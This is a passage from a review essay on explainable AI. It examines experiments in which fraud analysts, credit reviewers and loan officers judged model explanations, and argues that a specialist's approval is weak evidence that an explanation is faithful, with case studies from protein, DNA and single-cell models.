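| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
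| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2024 study, no explanation method significantly reduced the revenue lost or improved accuracy compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per case. Yet the share of decisions that analysts felt sure about rose by more than 10 percentage points when they had explanations.

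The analysts noticed that something was wrong with the worthless explanations, which were senseless lists of features. They were less confident than with the real explanations, and they rated the available information as much worse than when they had no explanation at all, although they could still see the same data and score. But they made no better decisions with the real explanations, losing about as much revenue with either kind.

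The experiment had only three analysts, and they saw the versions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the worthless ones last. Unfamiliarity may have caused some of the slowdown with SHAP. The order is less likely to explain the low ratings of the worthless explanations, because confidence otherwise tended to rise as the experiment went on.

### Why the fraud studies seem to disagree

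Neither Amarasinghe and colleagues nor Jesus and colleagues found that explanations made decisions significantly more accurate than the score alone did. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless describe the earlier study, by Jesus and colleagues, as finding a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, and they present their own conclusion as drastically different. In the earlier study, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but the difference was not significant, and accuracy was highest with the data alone. Explanations did significantly speed up decisions compared with the data alone.

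The studies differ on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by about 6 points in 2024. The 2021 result was significant only at the lenient 10% threshold Jesus and colleagues had chosen.

The share of fraud in the sample also affects which display looks best. An analyst who approved everything would be right 50% of the time in the 2021 sample and about 85% of the time in the 2024 sample. Analysts in the 2021 study were less likely to block purchases, whether fraudulent or legitimate, when they saw explanations than when they saw the data alone. If their error rates for each type of purchase had stayed the same in a sample with 15% fraud, they would have been more accurate with explanations (78–80%) than with the data alone (about 77%).

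Accuracy can also improve without helping the retailer. In 2024, analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it, although neither difference was significant. With LIME, they wrongly blocked 8% of legitimate purchases, compared with 12% with the score alone, but they caught 39% of the fraud instead of 49%. Under the assumed costs, a missed fraud loses the retailer almost four times as much money as a wrongly blocked order of the same value.

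### What the ratings followed

The analysts' ratings in the 2021 study did not follow accuracy either. Of the three methods, TreeInterpreter received the most positive answers, but accuracy was lowest with it. The analysts liked LIME least. They were better at judging speed. They rated LIME differently from the other two on whether it helped them decide faster, and they decided significantly more slowly with it than with TreeInterpreter.

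Plausibility may account for some of these preferences. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) measured how well each method's features matched those the analysts considered important. For fraudulent purchases, TreeInterpreter had the best match, at 2.21, followed by SHAP at 2.15 and LIME at 2.05. This fits the analysts' preferences, although the differences are small and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Jesus and colleagues suggest that repetition was another reason, as one feature appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations.

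The methods also explained the model differently. On average, only 53% of the features in a SHAP explanation also appeared in TreeInterpreter's explanation of the same case, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. The lists can't all contain the six features that mattered most, but neither study tested which list came closest.

Other researchers have also found a gap between ratings and results. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe an experiment that simulated matching research papers to reviewers. Most people who saw highlights from standard explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions. Highlights of passages that were similar in the two documents improved decisions, even though they did not explain the model at all.

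Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, who rated a box around the suspicious area combined with a written report as the best explanation, including for understandability and completeness. But across all the methods tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, though the explanations may not have caused that trust.

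### A correct explanation that hid errors

In the fraud studies, nobody knew how faithful the explanations were. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, used a simple algorithm whose rules they knew. In their experiment at the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, they asked 8,860 UK adults to accept or challenge five credit decisions about invented applicants. Three were wrong. One used false data about the applicant, one relied too heavily on a single feature, and one ignored relevant features such as an income of £280,000.

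Each participant saw one of four explanations. The comparison group saw all the data available to the algorithm, including data it did not use. A second group saw only the features the algorithm used, with the importance of each and whether it raised or lowered the chance of approval. A third also saw where the data came from and the average for past applicants. The fourth saw all of this and the exact rule behind the decision.

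| | Available data | Features used | Features and background | Features, background and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgements overall** | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| **Spotted false data** | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| **Spotted reliance on one feature** | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| **Spotted ignored features** | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| **Confident they could challenge a decision** | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

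The group that saw the exact rule had the most complete description of the algorithm but was the worst at noticing that the algorithm was wrong. Misunderstanding does not obviously explain this, since the groups that saw which features the algorithm used were 16 to 18 points better at identifying the most important one. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it instead of asking whether the rule was sensible, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

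Every group received some explanation, so the results do not show that people would do better without one. The participants were also ordinary consumers, and a credit analyst might be quicker to question a rule that ignores a high income.

### Explanations that people avoid

People may also avoid an explanation for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), the economist Alex Chan recruited people online to act as loan officers and allocate real $10,000 loans after an AI had labelled one borrower low risk and another high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

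Participants who earned a bonus if the loans were repaid were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. When they knew the explanation might involve race and gender, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip it than people whose pay did not depend on repayment. This difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender. In the design Chan registered in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the arbitrary detail was whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even.

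The participants had good reason to expect an explanation could make the decision harder. Those who learned that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable. A lender that counted how often its staff opened explanations would therefore learn something about their incentives but little about whether the explanations were faithful.

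A second experiment removed the question of fairness. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment had caused a high-risk label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because the label would be misleading if the gap had caused it. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan walked them through the reasoning, and the increase was 23.7%.

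### Explanations with no basis in a model

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that were unfaithful by design. Eighty people guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI, which the researchers had arranged to be right half the time. Forty of the participants also saw an explanation with each prediction. The researchers produced each explanation by picking a random line of the lyrics and asking ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had mattered most.

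Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations' plausibility, only two called them implausible. Some explanations mentioned a singer's delivery, which the supposed AI had no information about, but no participant pointed this out. People who saw explanations reported more trust in the AI than people who did not, with medians of −0.22 and −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2.

Their behaviour did not match, as people in both groups switched to the AI's answer only about 8% of the time when it contradicted their own. Seven people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten people without them. None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The study gives stronger evidence that people fail to notice made-up explanations than that such explanations change what people do.

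People may be easier to persuade in other settings. Participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to switch. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on the reasons language models give for their answers, cites two 2026 studies in which people often found such reasons persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

### What each study measured

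*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations in medical imaging, recommends measuring plausibility and faithfulness independently. None of the main experiments above measured the faithfulness of a real explanation. Some researchers set it by design, and the others left it unknown.

| Study | Approval | Task performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Willingness to recommend a model | Not measured | An invented score |
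| Jesus and colleagues | Ratings of usefulness | Accuracy and speed | Unknown |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Confidence and ratings of the information | Revenue lost, accuracy and speed | Unknown for the real methods |
| Belton and colleagues | Confidence and ratings of the information | Judging credit decisions | Known, because the researchers built the algorithm |
| Chan | Choosing or paying to see an explanation | Loan decisions and predictions of repayment | Not measured |
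| Spillner and colleagues | Reported trust and plausibility | Guessing results, with and without the AI | None, by design |

These experiments show that people can approve of an explanation that is unfaithful or unhelpful, but not how often this happens with the explanations specialists see at work. To find out, researchers would have to collect specialists' ratings of those explanations and experiment on the model to test whether the same explanations are faithful.

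## Whether a specialist's approval is evidence of faithfulness

Researchers often measure plausibility where they could have run an experiment on the model. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) (XAI stands for explainable AI) cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that evaluated their method with numbers, 68 used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria in the review. Anyone who treats plausibility as a sign of faithfulness relies on an argument like this one:

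1. The model predicts well.
2. A model that predicts well in this field does so by using the features that specialists know.
3. The explanation names those features.

Therefore, the explanation names what the model used.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises don't depend on where the explanation came from. A sentence copied from a radiology textbook would satisfy them as well as a heat map computed from the model. Even when the premises are true, the argument doesn't show that the explanation method detected anything in the model or that the method will be right about the next case.

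### Do good models use familiar features?

Developers can check whether a model predicts well, although the result depends on the test data. The marker model in the invented example predicted well on images from both hospitals combined, but no better than chance on images from either hospital alone.

It is much harder to know that a good model uses familiar features. It may use a shortcut, as some COVID-19 detection networks did when they relied on the left and right markers on X-rays. Tests at new hospitals exposed that shortcut, but they can't expose every one. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a model that relies on how a patient's body is positioned for the X-ray. If sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones at every hospital, the model will pass every test without using any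 sign of disease. Testing it at more hospitals helps only if one of them positions sick and healthy patients the same way. A single X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal which cue the model uses, but researchers may have to create that image themselves.

A model may also use a valid signal that specialists don't know about. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, cite researchers who found new concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. A grandmaster who judged explanations by whether they agreed with existing chess knowledge might have rejected an accurate account of those concepts.

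The premise is most reasonable when the inputs leave few alternatives. A credit model that receives only income, debts and repayment history has to use some of them. But it may use them in an unexpected way, such as treating a higher income as a sign of risk, and a bare list of important features would not reveal this.

### Does the explanation name those features?

A specialist can tell whether an explanation includes the expected features, but often sees only the examples a developer chose. Suppose a method highlights the lesion in 10% of X-rays by chance. A developer who runs it on 200 images will have about 20 convincing pictures, enough for a paper or a sales demonstration.

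*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, warns that an unreasonable-looking explanation can come from a bad model or from a bad explanation method, and that you can't tell which by looking at it. A reasonable-looking explanation may likewise come from a faithful method applied to a good model, or from a method that produces reasonable-looking explanations of any model.

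Specialists can better judge what a plausible explanation shows if they already know about either the model or the method. If experiments have shown that the method is faithful, a plausible explanation is evidence that the model uses sensible features. If developers already know that the model uses the lesion, a heat map that highlights the lesion is probably faithful. Specialists who don't know about the model or the method learn little about either from a plausible explanation.

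Oh and Jin argue that comparing an explanation with expert annotations can confirm the explanation only if the model already tracks the phenomenon. Their own example suggests that even this isn't enough, because a model can track illness perfectly by using body position, and a heat map that highlights the lungs would then misdescribe the model.

### Why the argument does not reach the model's interior

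Even if the premises are all true and the pneumonia model does use the cloudy patch in the lung, this shows only which part of the input it uses. It doesn't show that an internal part labelled "cloudy patch" contributes to the score, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count the objects in a picture and keep a separate list of numbers for each small region of it. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the lists for regions that contained objects, but replacing those lists with ones from another image no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count. An expert who looked for parts that match the count would therefore have approved of the final layer and overlooked the middle ones.

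Neuroscientists have met the same problem. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that researchers can read an object's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but that only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. Even an intervention may not reveal what a part does. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately impairs their singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions that receive signals from the silenced one.

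### How much approval changes the probability

Approval could still be useful evidence if the premises were true often enough. How useful it is depends on how often specialists approve of faithful explanations and how often they approve of unfaithful ones.

Suppose a method produces 100 faithful explanations and 100 unfaithful ones, and a specialist approves those that look plausible. If 80% of the faithful ones and 70% of the unfaithful ones look plausible, the specialist will approve 80 faithful and 70 unfaithful explanations. The probability that an approved explanation is faithful is then 80 out of 150, or 53%, compared with 50% before the specialist's review.

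If faithful explanations look plausible only 50% of the time, the specialist will approve 50 faithful explanations and 70 unfaithful ones. Approval now lowers the probability of faithfulness to 42%, and rejection raises it to 63%.

| Faithful explanations that look plausible | Unfaithful explanations that look plausible | Probability of faithfulness after approval | Probability of faithfulness after rejection |
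|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |
| 50% | 70% | 42% | 63% |
| 100% | 70% | 59% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

The situation in the second row is realistic. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a model that often relies on shortcuts will have many faithful explanations that look wrong, while an unfaithful method can look right whatever the model does. So approval is most misleading for the models whose faults people most need to find.

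Even in the third row, where the model always uses familiar features, approval raises the probability that an explanation is faithful to only 59%. Approval is weak evidence because too many unfaithful explanations also look plausible.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that once we have an explanation, its plausibility is no evidence of its faithfulness. Plausibility depends on the explanation and on human knowledge, while faithfulness depends on the explanation and on the model. Plausibility and faithfulness are therefore independent for any given explanation if human knowledge and the model are unrelated. But the model and human knowledge are often related, because specialists and models learn from the same world. For example, a model trained on protein data may come to use the binding sites that biologists have mapped. A specialist's approval is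 then some evidence of faithfulness, and its strength depends on how closely what the model uses matches what specialists know.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured plausibility and faithfulness on the same explanations. The models judged how two sentences were logically related, and people had marked the words that justified the right answer. Basu and Chakraborty measured plausibility by the overlap between those words and the top 20% of words in each explanation. For faithfulness, they checked how often the explanation's words preserved the model's prediction better than random sets of the same size. In all three models tested, the correlation between the two measures was within 0.04 of zero.

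This is evidence against a strong relationship but not against a weak one. The difference between 80% and 70% in the example above amounts to a correlation of about 0.12. With about 400 explanations per model, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Its measure of faithfulness was also unstable, which can hide a real correlation. For one model on this task, the score fell from 86% to 43% when Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other words instead of deleting them. In addition, the people who marked the words were not specialists judging a model in their own field.

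### What would make approval strong evidence

Approval would be much stronger evidence if unfaithful explanations rarely looked plausible. In the last row of the table, only 10% of unfaithful explanations look plausible, and approval raises the probability of faithfulness to 89%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that a check can support an explanation only if it could have refuted it.

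Precise explanations are easier to refute. A heat map that covers most of the chest will overlap with almost any lung disease, while one that covers only a small lesion could easily have missed it. But a precise match is evidence of faithfulness only if the method couldn't have found the lesion without the model. If the lesion is the most obvious shape in the image, an edge detector would find it too. A better test is whether an explanation of a protein model highlights a site that biologists map only later, since the method can't have copied the site from their annotations.

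Researchers can also measure how often specialists approve of unfaithful explanations. They could mix in decoys, such as heat maps made from a model with random weights or by a program that imitates radiologists' outlines, without telling the radiologists which are which. The decoys have to be convincing, because the fraud analysts who noticed that something was wrong with random features might not notice a sensible list of the wrong features. Researchers could estimate the approval rates for both faithful and unfaithful explanations by using models trained to rely on a known cue, such as the hospital marker. They should choose the cases at random and include some that the model gets wrong.

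Asking more specialists adds less evidence of faithfulness than it seems to. Ten radiologists who learned the same anatomy will probably approve the same lung map for the same reason, so their approvals are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

Experiments on the model usually provide better evidence. Suppose ablations on similar cases show that 90% of a method's explanations are faithful. With the approval rates of 80% and 70%, a specialist's approval of an explanation would raise the probability that it is faithful only from 90% to 91%.

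### Can a faithful explanation teach biology or medicine?

Biologists and doctors often want to learn about proteins or diseases as well as about the model. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation are not enough to reveal how a phenomenon works. Reliability measures how well the model's predictions match real outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model, but neither measures whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

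Suppose a cell makes an enzyme whenever at least two of three chemical signals, A, B and C, are present. One model counts the signals and predicts the enzyme if there are two or more. Another checks each pair (A and B, A and C, B and C) and predicts the enzyme if both signals in any pair are present. Both models agree with the cell on all eight combinations of signals. Researchers who examined each model could give a perfectly faithful explanation of its mechanism.

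Suppose the cell has a separate molecular switch for each pair. Only the second model works like the cell, but both have perfect accuracy and a perfectly faithful explanation. A biologist with the first model might wrongly conclude that the cell counts signals. A biologist with the second would reach the right conclusion, but Oh and Jin would call this luck, because the same evidence would have supported the wrong conclusion equally well. Either biologist could test the conclusion by disabling one switch in the cell. If this stops the enzyme when only A and B are present but not when only A and C are, the cell treats the pairs separately.

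Researchers could instead build a model that has to check pairs. A faithful explanation of that model would also be true of the cell, but only because the researchers had built the structure into the model. Oh and Jin add that such a model could still check each pair differently from the way the cell does.

This argument is convincing about internal mechanisms but less so about inputs and outcomes. "Any two signals are enough" is true of both models and of the cell, so a biologist could learn something from an explanation that is faithful to a model's behaviour. For that, the model must be right both when experimenters change the signals and when they only observe them. Biologists would have to experiment on cells to check this, which supports Oh and Jin's view that the necessary evidence comes from outside the model.

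A faithful explanation of a reliable model can therefore only suggest how a phenomenon might work. Oh and Jin think such a suggestion deserves attention only if it fits existing theory, agrees with other evidence or can be tested. Hu and colleagues also treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world, which scientists must then test with new data or experiments.

### Judging explanations by their use

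If a faithful explanation gives biologists only a hypothesis, they may wonder why it has to be faithful. An unfaithful explanation could also point to a real binding site, and a laboratory experiment would confirm the site wherever the idea came from.

This is a good reason not to discard an idea just because it came from an unfaithful explanation. But the model's accuracy is not evidence for a hypothesis about features the model doesn't use, so the idea is worth no more than the same guess from another source. The argument also gives no reason to favour explanations that specialists approve of, since these tend to repeat what is already known and are less likely than surprising ones to suggest something new.

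In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations written by AI help to predict the results of experiments. They had a language model forecast the effects of 336 planned changes to machine-learning systems, including some that predict whether chemicals are toxic. They gave the model a description of each change alone, with an explanation written for that case, or with an explanation written for another case. They could not confirm that the explanations made the forecasts more accurate.

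In the toxicity experiments, explanations made repeated forecasts more consistent. The gap between two forecasts of the same result shrank by 64.5% with the right explanation and by 59.1% with an explanation from another case, but the average error hardly changed. In a separate test, explanations that the researchers wrote from a known mechanism reduced the error by 2.6 percentage points, so the forecaster could benefit from a good explanation. The study doesn't show whether human scientists would have benefited more from the AI's explanations.

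Other researchers propose judging explanations by whether they improve decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal decision-maker who knows how inputs relate to outcomes gains nothing from an explanation computed from the input and the prediction. Real people may still benefit, because the explanation can help them use information they would otherwise miss.

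Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Heat maps made with LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heat maps highlighting random words raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap, at 7 to 13 points for LIME and 3 to 10 for random words. A website might reasonably use either kind to catch fake reviews, even though the random highlights contain no information about the model.

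Most people who want to judge explanations by their usefulness still care about faithfulness. Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible, but they also want researchers to test claims about a model's mechanism by changing parts of the model. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) accepts that perfect faithfulness may be unnecessary for some tasks, but argues that an explanation must be highly faithful to be useful.

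Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose explanations that tell a practitioner why a recommendation makes sense, to complement explanations of how the algorithm reached it. *From Plausible to Actionable* suggests that a language model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. It also warns that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is too strong if the doctor can check the evidence against the patient's records and doesn't rely on the explanation as an account of the model.

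Unfaithful explanations can be acceptable when people can check the content for themselves, as a biologist does in the laboratory. They can also be acceptable when a trial has shown that they improve decisions, as long as the model and the cases stay similar to those in the trial.

Unfaithful explanations are not acceptable when a decision depends on how the model works, such as whether to install the pneumonia model at a hospital site without the markers it relies on. A doctor may look at a map that highlights a cloudy patch in the lung, agree that the patch is a good reason to diagnose pneumonia, and be right about the patient, even though the model did not use the patch.

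## Biology: features that match known biology but may not drive the prediction

Biologists can check an explanation against established laboratory findings, so they don't have to rely on whether it looks right. Swiss-Prot, a protein database, records which amino acids form binding sites and other known structures. UniBind records where transcription factors, the proteins that turn genes up or down, attach to DNA, and TRRUST records which genes each factor regulates.

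A comparison with a database can cover thousands of cases and gives the same answer whoever makes it. But it measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Researchers may be able to read a fact from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it to make predictions, so they still have to test a match by changing the activations.

### Features of protein models

ESM-2 is a language model that reads proteins as strings of amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Elana Simon and James Zou trained SAEs on its activations and compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot. They scored each pair with F1, which is high only if the feature is active mainly on amino acids that belong to the concept (precision) and is active on most examples of the concept (recall). They counted a pair as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched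 a concept, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the model's own neurons in any layer matched a concept, covering 15 concepts.

These counts depend on how Simon and Zou define recall. For example, one feature is active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a stretch of protein hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 1.1% if every amino acid counts separately and 100% if finding any part of a domain is enough. Simon and Zou chose the second definition, which is reasonable because the model may need only those two positions to recognise the domain. But the label "tyrosine recombinase domain" then covers far more of the protein than the feature is active on.

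As a control, they also trained SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. None of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched a single type of amino acid. Heap and colleagues, by contrast, found that features from randomised language models could score about as well as features from trained ones. The results probably differ because the studies had different standards for a good label. In the language experiments, a label for a single word was enough. The protein equivalent is a feature for one of the 20 types of amino acid, which cannot pick out a binding site because each type occurs throughout a protein.

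The control is good evidence that the matches reflect something ESM-2 learned, but it doesn't show that ESM-2 uses the matched features. To test this, Simon and Zou changed the values of particular features and found interpretable changes in the model's predictions, including at amino acids they had not edited, so these features can influence the output. Korznikov and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because researchers could also steer a language model with directions that an SAE had hardly learned. The count of 2,548 features is based only on matching.

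Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activate a feature to different degrees, and Claude wrote a description of the feature. Claude then used that description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. A wrong description would probably have failed this test, so the result supports Claude's descriptions of when the features are active.

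In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (the InterProt study), Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) also trained SAEs on ESM-2. They found that the model represents a protein with both general features and features specific to one protein family. They trained linear probes on these features to predict how well a protein withstands heat and where in the cell it is found. The probes picked out parts of the sequence that biologists already knew to affect these properties.

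A probe's success shows that ESM-2's activations contain the information, but not that ESM-2 uses it. Adams and colleagues treat predictive features with no known function as hypotheses for biologists to investigate, which makes sense even if ESM-2 doesn't use those features.

Even when a feature affects the output, its biological label can make the model seem to represent more biology than it does. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) investigates how ESM-2 predicts protein structure. The investigation began with a consistent error, in which ESM-2 predicted structured fragments for isoforms, which are variant forms of a protein. As its title indicates, the paper attributes the model's ability to statistics about which short sequence patterns occur together in evolution. A feature labelled "binding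 site" may therefore respond to a pattern that evolution has preserved at such sites, without representing how binding works.

### How genomics papers check explanations

Most researchers in genomics do much less checking than Simon and Zou. For *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) searched for papers from 2010 to 2025 whose abstracts mentioned both explanation and a subject such as DNA, proteins or gene activity. They used a language model to extract information from the 3,575 papers they found. One of the three researchers checked 100 of them by hand and agreed with the language model 98% of the time.

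Of the papers reviewed, 86% used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, in which researchers look at the explanation and decide whether it makes sense. Only 2.81% included laboratory experiments to check what the explanation suggested. Most papers showed one to three examples where the explanation agreed with known biology, typically without saying whether the researchers had looked at others.

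The percentages are only a rough guide to how researchers test explanations, because some of the papers may not have relied on an explanation for any biological claim. The search terms included "interpretability" and "attention mechanism", which researchers often use to describe a model they have built. The pattern is still worrying, because researchers could find a few successes to present at almost any failure rate. Even a laboratory experiment can confirm only that a stretch of DNA is a real binding site, not that the model used it.

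### An audit of five methods on DNA models

Zhou, Huang and Li then tested what can go wrong when researchers rely on one method and a few examples. They trained three existing DNA models, called DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, to predict whether a transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA. They explained the predictions with LIME and four other methods:

- **In silico mutagenesis** changes the DNA letters one at a time and records how much the prediction moves.
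- **Integrated gradients** adds up the slopes of the model's score along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- **DeepLIFT** compares the model's activity on the real input with its activity on a reference input, and traces the difference back to individual letters.
- **The Categorical Jacobian (CJ)** measures how changing one letter affects the letters the model predicts elsewhere. Zhou, Huang and Li averaged these effects to get one score per position.

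The methods often disagreed. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put all positions in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The highest average correlation for any pair was 0.373, between in silico mutagenesis and LIME, and the lowest was −0.021, between integrated gradients and CJ.

Agreement was better for the most important positions. Zhou, Huang and Li compared pairs of methods by taking the top 20 positions from each and dividing the number shared by the number that appeared in either list. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.494. That score means their lists shared about 13 of 20 positions, or roughly two thirds, though Zhou, Huang and Li interpret it as agreement on fewer than half. If the methods are all meant to answer the same question, low agreement means that at least some of them must be wrong, but it doesn't show which ones.

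#### Overlap with known binding sites

The biological test measured how much the stretch of DNA with the highest total importance overlapped with the known binding site, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. It used five transcription factors chosen to challenge the methods in different ways. The table gives results for Nucleotide Transformer v3, the most accurate of the three models.

| Transcription factor | Reason for choosing it | Accuracy of the model | Overlap with the known site |
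|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear binding pattern | 95.0% | Median above 0.5 for every method |
| MAX | Long, clear binding pattern | 88.5% | Medians mostly 0.2–0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short pattern of about six letters | 94.1% | Medians mostly 0.2–0.4, but near 0 for CJ |
| SP1 | Binds in regions rich in G and C | 87.2% | Near 0 for most sequences |
| TBP | Binds in regions rich in A and T | 85.3% | Near 0 for most sequences |

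Zhou, Huang and Li included MAX as an easy case on which any valid method should succeed, yet the overlap was poor. The results for GATA1 show that high accuracy didn't guarantee a good match either. In one example sequence, LIME highlights the known site precisely, but in another the important positions lie entirely outside it. The second outcome was far more common for most of the transcription factors.

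The near-zero results for SP1 and TBP have two possible causes. The model may use the binding site while the explanations miss it, or the model may rely on the general composition of the DNA, such as the proportion of G and C. In the second case, an explanation that gives weight to DNA outside the site could be faithful. The model could have learned this shortcut from its training data, because Zhou, Huang and Li matched the sequences without binding to those with binding by chromosome and length but do not mention matching by composition. They too suspect that composition affected the explanations.

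Researchers could help distinguish these causes by scrambling the letters within the binding site, which destroys the pattern but keeps the composition. If the model's score stayed high, it would not depend on that site, and biologists would be wrong to reject an explanation for failing to highlight it.

#### Comparing biology with faithfulness

Zhou, Huang and Li also ran deletion and insertion tests, replacing DNA letters with N, the symbol for an unknown letter. For CTCF, the model's score fell fastest when they removed positions in the order given by in silico mutagenesis. It fell next fastest with LIME and integrated gradients, and most slowly with DeepLIFT and CJ. Yet all five methods matched the known CTCF sites reasonably well, so a biologist who judged them by this match would have had little reason to suspect that they differed this much in faithfulness.

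In silico mutagenesis has an advantage in the deletion test because it ranks positions by changing them, much as the test does. CJ has a disadvantage because it measures how the model predicts DNA letters rather than binding. CJ also had the lowest overlap for GATA1, so a weak method can score poorly on both kinds of test. Integrated gradients did best in the deletion test for most of the transcription factors, so even the ranking of methods by faithfulness depended on the transcription factor.

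For SP1 and TBP, removing the top-ranked positions hardly lowered the score, whichever method had ranked them. Zhou, Huang and Li conclude that none of the methods reliably found what drove the predictions. But a model that relies on overall composition, such as the proportion of G and C across the whole sequence, would produce a similar result even with a perfect explanation. No short list of positions contains that cue, so the score would fall slowly in whatever order the tester removed letters.

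### Gene regulation in Geneformer's attention

Researchers have also looked for gene regulation in the attention weights of models trained on single-cell data. Geneformer was trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells and represents each cell as a list of genes ordered by activity. Researchers often take a large attention weight from one gene to another as a sign that one regulates the other.

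*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared Geneformer's attention weights with known biology. In the first layer, the weights were best at identifying proteins that interact physically, with an AUROC of 0.64. In later layers, they were better at identifying regulatory gene pairs in TRRUST, reaching 0.75 in layer 15 (of 18, numbered from 0). A biologist seeing this might reasonably conclude that the later layers compute which genes regulate which.

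Kendiukhov then tested the attention weights on laboratory data from K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells. Biologists had used a technique called CRISPRi to turn down one chosen gene at a time. For each of 280 genes turned down this way, Kendiukhov tested whether attention could identify the other genes whose activity changed. Attention in layer 13 scored 0.704, almost the same as the 0.703 from a simple correlation between the activities of two genes.

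Ranking genes by how much their activity normally varies, an even simpler measure, did much better. It scored 0.881 without using any information about which gene the biologists had turned down. Some genes seem to change easily whatever happens to the cell. Combining variability with two other simple statistics about each gene raised the score to 0.895, and adding attention changed it by −0.0004. In a second type of cell, attention scored higher than correlation (0.747 versus 0.658), but the simple statistics scored 0.942, and adding attention raised that by only 0.0001.

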